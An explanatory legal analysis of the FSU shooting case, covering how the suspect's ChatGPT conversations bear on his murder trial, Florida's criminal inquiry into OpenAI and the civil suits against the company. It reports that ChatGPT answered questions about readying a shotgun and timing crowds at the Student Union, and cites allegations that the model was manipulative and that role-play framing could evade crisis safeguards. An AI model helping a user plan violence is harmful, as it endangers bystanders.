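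WHNZ's *AI Report* (2026) says the study highlights the FSU case and claims that AI is making mass shootings worse. The summary Knighton quotes is more cautious, referring to incidents and "patterns of dangerous chatbot behavior" without estimating how many shootings chatbots have caused or made deadlier. Even if a collection of cases shows that chatbots helped people who went on to shoot someone, it does not establish whether those people would have done so without that help.

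Everytown wants chatbots to refuse to give certain unsafe information about guns. It also recommends a "crisis response protocol" and human review of the conversation when someone who has recently discussed guns shows violent or suicidal intent.

That rule would probably have flagged Ikner, because he wrote about suicide and asked about guns on the same morning. The system could have applied it without detecting that he might attack the campus. If he raised the subjects in separate conversations, the system would have had to check across them. The rule would also flag many suicidal gun owners who threaten nobody else, but they need help urgently too, so those alarms would still be useful.

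Knighton, who writes for the gun-rights site Bearing Arms, agrees that AI companies should address the problem, but he distrusts Everytown's definition of violence. He points out that self-defense is also violent and asks whether talking about it should trigger a human review. His objection is reasonable for the part of the rule about violence but much weaker for the part about suicide, the subject on which Ikner's messages were most explicit.

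The study also recommends that chatbots tell people to keep guns away from anyone in acute distress and explain court orders that can temporarily remove guns. Huffman (2026), in *Putting a Thumb on One Side of the Debate*, quotes these proposals and finds "some good content" in the study, but thinks it goes too far. Such advice is most useful to relatives who know that someone is in danger, but Ikner confided in ChatGPT, and the guns came from his parents' home.

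Twenty-one American prosecutors made similar demands in letters to OpenAI and other AI companies on 3 December, AsiaOne reported. They want a crisis protocol that users cannot switch off by calling the conversation a role-play, and human review of high-risk conversations about guns. They also complained that OpenAI has no policy requiring it to alert the police when users indicate a plan to harm others. OpenAI said in its April statement that it does notify the police of imminent and credible risks, but the company decides which risks qualify.

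## What could the chats prove in court, against Ikner and against OpenAI?

The chats are good evidence of what Ikner was thinking before the shooting, which helps the State Attorney's Office because it must prove that he decided to kill. They are poor evidence of what anyone at OpenAI knew or wanted, so they are less useful to the prosecutors investigating the company, who would probably have to prove that somebody there meant to help him. The people suing OpenAI don't have to prove that anyone meant harm, but they must first convince a judge that a company can be liable for its chatbot's answers.

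### Premeditation

Under section 782.04 of the Florida Statutes, a killing is first-degree murder if the killer acted from a "premeditated design" to kill the victim or anyone else. So it doesn't matter that Robert Morales and Tiru Chabba were apparently strangers to the gunman. Florida's standard jury instructions describe premeditation as a conscious decision to kill, made early enough to allow some reflection, but they set no minimum time between the decision and the killing.

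About two and a half hours before the first shot, Ikner asked how many victims it takes to get media coverage. Prosecutors could combine that message with his questions about FSU, the Student Union, prison and the two guns to argue that he had been thinking about an attack all morning. In the published messages he never wrote that he had decided to kill anyone, so jurors would have to infer the decision from his questions. His lawyers could suggest an innocent reason for each question, but they would struggle to find one that also explained why he allegedly arrived on campus with two guns.

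Prosecutors may not need the chats to prove premeditation in the two killings. At a hearing in May 2026, Circuit Judge Lance Neff said that "two of the alleged acts are allegedly on videotape", according to ClickOrlando's *FSU shooting suspect appears in court for first time*. He asked what the defence would gain from dozens of witnesses to the same events. The chats would mainly add evidence of what Ikner was thinking about before he reached the campus.

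The chats may matter more for the attempted murder charge involving a person police call J.W., at whom Ikner allegedly pointed the shotgun. Because the gun did not fire, his lawyers could argue that he only wanted to frighten J.W. But about three minutes earlier, he had asked ChatGPT how to make that gun ready to fire.

The messages could also suggest a motive. Prosecutors don't have to prove one, but jurors often want to know why someone would shoot strangers, and investigators have found no other explanation. Vandana Joshi's *Complaint* alleges that Ikner wanted "national attention". His questions about media coverage support that but don't prove it, since he might have asked them out of anger or because he wanted people to notice his despair.

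### Mental state

State Attorney Jack Campbell has said the defence is still working on matters concerning Ikner's mental status, WTXL reported. That could mean a claim of insanity, doubts about whether he is fit to stand trial, or evidence for sentencing. No outlet has reported that his lawyers have chosen an insanity defence.

The chats would make an insanity defence difficult. Under section 775.027, Ikner would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that a mental illness kept him from knowing what he was doing, what the consequences would be, or that it was wrong. On the morning of the attack he asked whether most school shooters are convicted and what kind of prison they go to. Someone who asks that probably understands that shooting people is a crime. Florida's jury instructions also rule out insanity for a person who thought his act was morally right but knew it was illegal.

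Ikner's messages about loneliness and suicide suggest serious distress but not insanity. Florida's Supreme Court held in *Chestnut v. State* (1989) that a defendant cannot argue that a mental illness short of insanity kept him from forming the intent to kill, though many other places allow that argument. Depression alone would therefore not reduce the charge. The messages would probably help his lawyers more at sentencing.

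### The death penalty

If the jury convicts Ikner of first-degree murder, the same jurors will hear further evidence and decide whether to recommend death. Under section 921.141, they must first all agree that prosecutors have proved at least one aggravating factor, a circumstance that makes the crime worse. Eight of the twelve can then recommend a death sentence, and the judge makes the final decision.

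One aggravating factor is that the killer acted in a "cold, calculated, and premeditated manner". Florida's courts require more than ordinary premeditation for this, and look for calm reflection and a careful plan. Ikner's practical questions would help prosecutors show planning, but he also wrote about his self-worth and suicide the same morning, so his lawyers could argue that he was desperate rather than cold. Another factor, knowingly creating a great risk of death to many people, would be easier to prove, and prosecutors could try to do so without the messages.

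The defence can respond with mitigating factors. The statute lists extreme mental or emotional disturbance, the defendant's age (Ikner was 20) and the lack of a significant criminal history, and it lets jurors consider almost anything else in his background. Ikner's suicidal messages go back to March 2024, before he faced a murder charge, so jurors may trust them more than what he tells a psychologist in jail.

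If the defense used Ikner's chats about loneliness to gain the jury's sympathy, prosecutors could respond with other parts of the record, such as his questions about Timothy McVeigh or his statement that he identified with fascists, which might make jurors less sympathetic.

Ikner's lawyers could also blame ChatGPT. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, helped them by saying that the chatbot would face murder charges if it were a person, although his opinion doesn't bind Campbell's office. An accomplice's guilt does not excuse the person who fired the gun, so the argument would be of little use before a conviction, but jurors could give it some weight at sentencing. The published messages offer limited support for it, since none shows ChatGPT urging Ikner to hurt anyone.

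### Would the judge admit the messages?

News coverage of the case mentions no motion to keep the chats out of the trial and no ruling on them. Neff would decide any dispute under Florida's Evidence Code, chapter 90 of the statutes.

Prosecutors would first have to offer enough evidence that Ikner wrote the messages. OpenAI's records or data from his phone could connect the account to him, and the pictures he uploaded of himself and the details he wrote about his life would help. His lawyers could argue that someone else might have written a particular message, but that would be hard to believe about the conversations on the morning of the attack.

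Hearsay is a statement made outside court that a lawyer offers to prove that what it says is true. Courts usually exclude it, but section 90.803 allows prosecutors to use a defendant's own statements against him. His lawyers can't use this exception to introduce messages that help him, so they would need another, such as the one for statements about a person's feelings at the time. At sentencing, the judge can allow hearsay if the other side has a fair chance to rebut it.

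ChatGPT's answers should be easier to admit. The hearsay rule covers statements by people, and prosecutors would be offering the answers to show what Ikner had read, not to prove that they were true. The time ChatGPT gave for the busiest period at the Union, for example, would be relevant even if it was wrong.

Neff can also exclude relevant evidence under section 90.403 if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as evidence. The questions about FSU and the guns would probably pass that test easily. The sexual role-play and the contact with a 15-year-old girl have little to do with the shooting and could turn jurors against Ikner, so Neff would probably exclude them unless the defence made them relevant. A ruling on the McVeigh questions is harder to predict. They might show an interest in mass killing, but Ikner asked those with known dates at least six months before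 the attack.

If prosecutors read out part of a conversation, the defence can ask for the rest when fairness requires it. That could matter for Ikner's questions about school shootings, which look different beside ordinary questions about politics or homework.

The defence might also challenge how investigators obtained the messages, which officials have not explained. If investigators needed a warrant for the content and didn't get one, the judge could exclude it.

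Jurors in a Los Angeles arson trial in June 2026 heard that ChatGPT had pushed back against the defendant. It hardly did so in Ikner's published chats from the day of the shooting, so Florida prosecutors would struggle to argue that he went ahead despite its warnings.

### The trial date and the jury

Ikner's trial is due to begin on 8 June 2027. After a first postponement in 2025, the court had planned to hold it in October 2026. At a hearing in May 2026, Ikner's lawyer, Blake Johnson, asked for more time. He said the volume of evidence, including the chatbot conversations, and the attorney general's investigation of OpenAI had complicated the case, according to WUWF's *The accused gunman in last year's FSU shooting* (2026). He called the proposed deadlines "virtually impossible" to meet.

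Neff disagreed that the case was complicated and said Ikner was entitled to "a fair trial, not a perfect trial". He also reminded the lawyers that Florida's constitution gives victims a right to see the case resolved, ClickOrlando reported. The lawyers may need to question some witnesses in Norway, where Ikner has ties, and this could delay the case.

In August the court still planned to start choosing jurors on 19 October, and Campbell said preparations were on schedule. By September the court had moved the trial to the following June. Campbell told WTXL that he would rather take the time now than risk problems on appeal, and that his office would need time to respond if the defence brought in new experts. He expects the trial to last about three weeks, with potentially hundreds of witnesses. No later change had been reported by early December 2026.

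Publishing the chats has made it harder to find jurors who know little about the case. At the August hearing, Johnson asked to question potential jurors in small groups and perhaps individually, according to WTXL (2026). He cited the publicity and the need for "death qualification", in which the court removes people whose views on the death penalty would keep them from following the law. Neff said that having heard about the case doesn't by itself disqualify a juror, and that the local appeals court had set the standard for such objections "pretty high". He plans to use written questionnaires.

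The questionnaires could ask what people have read about ChatGPT. Even if Neff excludes the McVeigh questions, some potential jurors may already know about them. Others may have seen the false headline that ChatGPT told Ikner to target children.

### Could OpenAI be guilty of murder?

Uthmeier's criminal investigation depends on section 777.011 of the Florida Statutes. Under that section, anyone who aids, abets, counsels, hires or otherwise procures a crime is a "principal in the first degree" if someone commits or attempts it, even if the helper is not at the scene.

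Florida's standard jury instructions make clear what prosecutors would have to prove against a helper:

- **A crime.** Somebody murdered Morales and Chabba, and prosecutors would have little difficulty showing that. They could in principle do so before a jury had convicted Ikner.
- **Help.** The defendant must have said or done something that encouraged, assisted or advised the killer. ChatGPT's answers about the handgun and the Union might qualify, even if Ikner could have managed without them. Its last answer is a weaker example, because the shotgun did not fire.
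- **Intent.** The defendant must have consciously wanted the crime to happen and meant the words or act to help.

It is very hard to see how prosecutors could prove intent. Criminal law treats a corporation as a person, but not a chatbot. A corporation acts through its employees, and no published evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI had read Ikner's messages before the attack, let alone wanted him to carry it out. Managers may have known that some users would ask for help with violence, but that is different from intending this crime. When Uthmeier imagines ChatGPT as a person, he skips the intent requirement, which is the part of the rule OpenAI could most easily contest.

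To convict even a human who had given the same answers, prosecutors would have to show that this person wanted the attack to succeed, not just that they understood the danger.

Manslaughter by culpable negligence, under section 782.07, might suit the facts better because it requires reckless disregard for human life but not intent to kill. Prosecutors would still have to connect that recklessness to the deaths. The Florida Attorney General's Office mentioned only the rule on principals when it announced the investigation. Uthmeier said prosecutors had charged corporations before, but acknowledged that examining the possible criminality of a language model would take his office into "uncharted territory", according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role*.

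### The subpoenas

Prosecutors asked for OpenAI's policies on threats and on cooperation with the police, and for the date of every change to them between 1 March 2024 and 17 April 2026. Those dates could show which rules applied on the day of the shooting.

Along with the management charts, they want a list of everyone who worked on ChatGPT, with job titles, for 1 March 2024, 1 October 2024 and 17 April 2025. The list would help investigators decide whom to question. The remaining items, OpenAI's public statements and media releases about the shooting, are mostly available already.

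The published list does not mention Ikner's account. It does not request automated warnings about his messages, reviewers' notes or emails about him. Those records would be the best evidence of whether anyone at OpenAI knew. The prosecutors may have requested them separately or wanted the names of the staff first. Policies and charts could provide evidence of negligence by showing that OpenAI had poor rules or ignored good ones, but they would not show that anyone intended to help a murderer.

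No charges against OpenAI had been reported by early December 2026. In late September, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) still described an inquiry into possible charges.

Uthmeier has proposed a law that would create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots "engage in crimes" (Espy, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*, 8 September 2026). The proposal suggests he doubts that existing law is sufficient, though he may also want a clearer rule for future cases. He could not use the new law in this case, because the US Constitution bars states from punishing conduct under criminal laws passed after it occurred.

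### The civil lawsuits

Five known lawsuits against OpenAI concern the shooting at least in part. Survivors and a widow brought four in federal court, and the state brought the other. The latest survivor to sue, Reese Gourley, is from Pennsylvania (DeBois, 2026, *Victim of FSU mass shooting sues ChatGPT for role in crime*).

| Who is suing | Over what | When, in 2026 | Defendants | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
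| Vandana Joshi | The death of her husband, Tiru Chabba | 10 May | Eleven OpenAI entities and Ikner | *Complaint* |
| State of Florida | Unfair and deceptive trade practices | 1 June | Five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman | *Complaint* |
| Madison Askins | Her injuries | 14 July | Six OpenAI entities and Altman | *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* |
| Elizabeth Mall | Her injuries | 14 July | Six OpenAI entities and Altman | *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* |
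| Reese Gourley | Her injuries | August | OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliates | WTXL |

Mall's lawsuit uses nearly the same wording as Askins's, so it adds another injured person but little independent evidence about the chats. The judges' initials in the case numbers show that the court first assigned the Joshi, Askins and Mall cases to three different judges. If the cases stay separate, those judges could disagree about the same messages.

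*OpenAI Sued Over Alleged Role of ChatGPT* (Agraz, 2026) reports that Joshi is seeking compensation for the family and punitive damages. In Florida, punitive damages require intentional misconduct or gross negligence. This helps explain why Joshi's lawyers go beyond the chats and allege that OpenAI received internal warnings in 2024 that GPT-4o was manipulative, but released it anyway.

### Was OpenAI negligent?

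To win a negligence claim, Joshi and the survivors must show that OpenAI had a duty to take reasonable care to protect people like them, that it failed to, and that the failure caused their losses. Joshi's lawyers say the company should have built ChatGPT to stop taking part in conversations like Ikner's and to alert a human when the police might need to investigate. They allege that Ikner's messages, taken together, "would have led any thinking human to conclude" that he was planning to hurt others.

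Besides denying that it could have known of the plan, OpenAI argued in September that it had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, Law360 reported. American law generally doesn't require people to protect strangers from somebody else's crime, so a passer-by who overhears a threat usually has no duty to act. Courts make exceptions, for example when a defendant has a special relationship with the dangerous person or the victim.

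The victims' lawyers accuse OpenAI of more than failing to warn the police, because ChatGPT gave Ikner information when he asked for it. This is a good argument because people who act generally have to take reasonable care not to create a foreseeable risk, even if they have no duty to rescue anyone. The dispute may therefore depend on whether the court treats the case as a failure to warn the police or as a case of software helping a dangerous user.

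The chats help lawyers for Joshi and the survivors argue that OpenAI should have noticed, particularly Ikner's question about whether a certain number of victims at FSU would attract coverage. But to prove it, the lawyers would also need to know what OpenAI's systems could detect in April 2025 and how its staff handled similar cases.

### Is ChatGPT a defective product?

Under Florida's product liability law, a manufacturer can be liable for a dangerously defective product even if it was careful. Both buyers and injured bystanders can sue, which matters here because none of the victims was harmed while using ChatGPT. But the rule covers only products, and OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a product.

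Askins's lawyers seem to have prepared for that argument. They describe ChatGPT's sycophancy, personality, memory and system for referring conversations to human reviewers as "design features" that engineers can adjust. A claim about how OpenAI built these features looks more like a complaint about a faulty machine than does a claim that ChatGPT should not have told Ikner when the Union was busy, which is closer to a complaint about a book's contents.

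Courts have been reluctant to treat the information in books as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia liable after two people relied on it and became seriously ill. That case concerned allegedly false information, while the lawyers suing OpenAI mostly complain that ChatGPT gave Ikner correct answers. The judges distinguished the encyclopedia from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools, but ChatGPT has something in common with both.

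A Florida case about another chatbot is more encouraging for the victims. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of a wrongful-death suit against the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters. She let the product liability claims continue as far as they concerned the app's design and not the ideas its characters expressed. Her decision doesn't bind the judges in Tallahassee, but they could use its reasoning to hear claims about missing safeguards without making OpenAI liable for every harmful fact ChatGPT provides.

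### Free speech and Section 230

Joshi's lawyers told the court in October that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment's free speech protection to "shield its conduct", according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Conway had rejected that defence in the Character.AI case, at least at that early stage, as Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) explains.

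The First Amendment does not protect every published instruction. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed relatives of three murder victims to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But the publisher had conceded, for the sake of argument, that it intended to help criminals. OpenAI denies that intent, and ChatGPT answers ordinary questions for a huge number of people, so the ruling helps Joshi less than it first appears.

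Her lawyers also expect OpenAI to rely on Section 230, a federal law that generally protects online services from liability for what other people post. They argue that it doesn't apply because ChatGPT writes its own answers. This seems right for the answers, although no source reports that a court has decided the question in these cases.

### Did ChatGPT cause the injuries?

Even a careless company with a defective product is liable only for harm it caused. The claim by Askins's lawyers that Ikner could not have carried out the attack without ChatGPT is too strong, because he found the guns at home and already knew the campus.

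They could make the more modest argument that the attack would have happened later or hurt fewer people if ChatGPT had refused to answer. Their best evidence is the answers about the handgun and the busiest time at the Union, but they would have to show that Ikner relied on those answers. They could also argue that a warning to the police would have stopped him, but they would have to prove that OpenAI could have recognised the danger early enough.

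Liability also depends on whether the harm was a foreseeable result of the company's conduct. OpenAI argues that a chatbot is not liable when somebody uses factual information to commit a crime, which places the responsibility on the gunman's decision. A deliberate crime often breaks the legal connection between an earlier mistake and an injury, but not if the defendant should have guarded against that kind of crime. The victims' lawyers will argue that Ikner's questions made such a crime foreseeable.

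The evidence of premeditation in the chats makes it easier for OpenAI to argue that Ikner would have attacked anyway. Joshi's lawyers themselves allege that he premeditated the shooting. They can still argue that ChatGPT made a planned attack worse, but they will find it harder to claim that the chatbot gave him the idea.

### OpenAI's motions to dismiss

OpenAI's September motion was probably aimed at Joshi's lawsuit, since her lawyers answered a free-speech defence soon afterwards. Law360 reported that OpenAI asked the court in October to dismiss three suits, probably those of Askins, Mall and Gourley. No ruling on either motion had been reported by early December 2026.

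At this stage, a judge assumes the facts in a complaint are true and decides whether the law would allow the claim. So OpenAI could win without anyone testing the plaintiffs' account of the chats. If a suit survives, the plaintiffs' lawyers can demand OpenAI's internal records and question its employees under oath, and may learn whether its systems flagged Ikner before the attack.

### The state's lawsuit

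Florida's own suit accuses OpenAI and Altman of marketing ChatGPT as safe while hiding its risks (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The state could win by proving that OpenAI misled consumers, without proving that ChatGPT caused anyone's death.

A federal judge sent the consumer protection case back to state court in September, according to *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026). A state judge may therefore interpret the chats in that case while federal judges consider whether the same messages support claims for death and injury.
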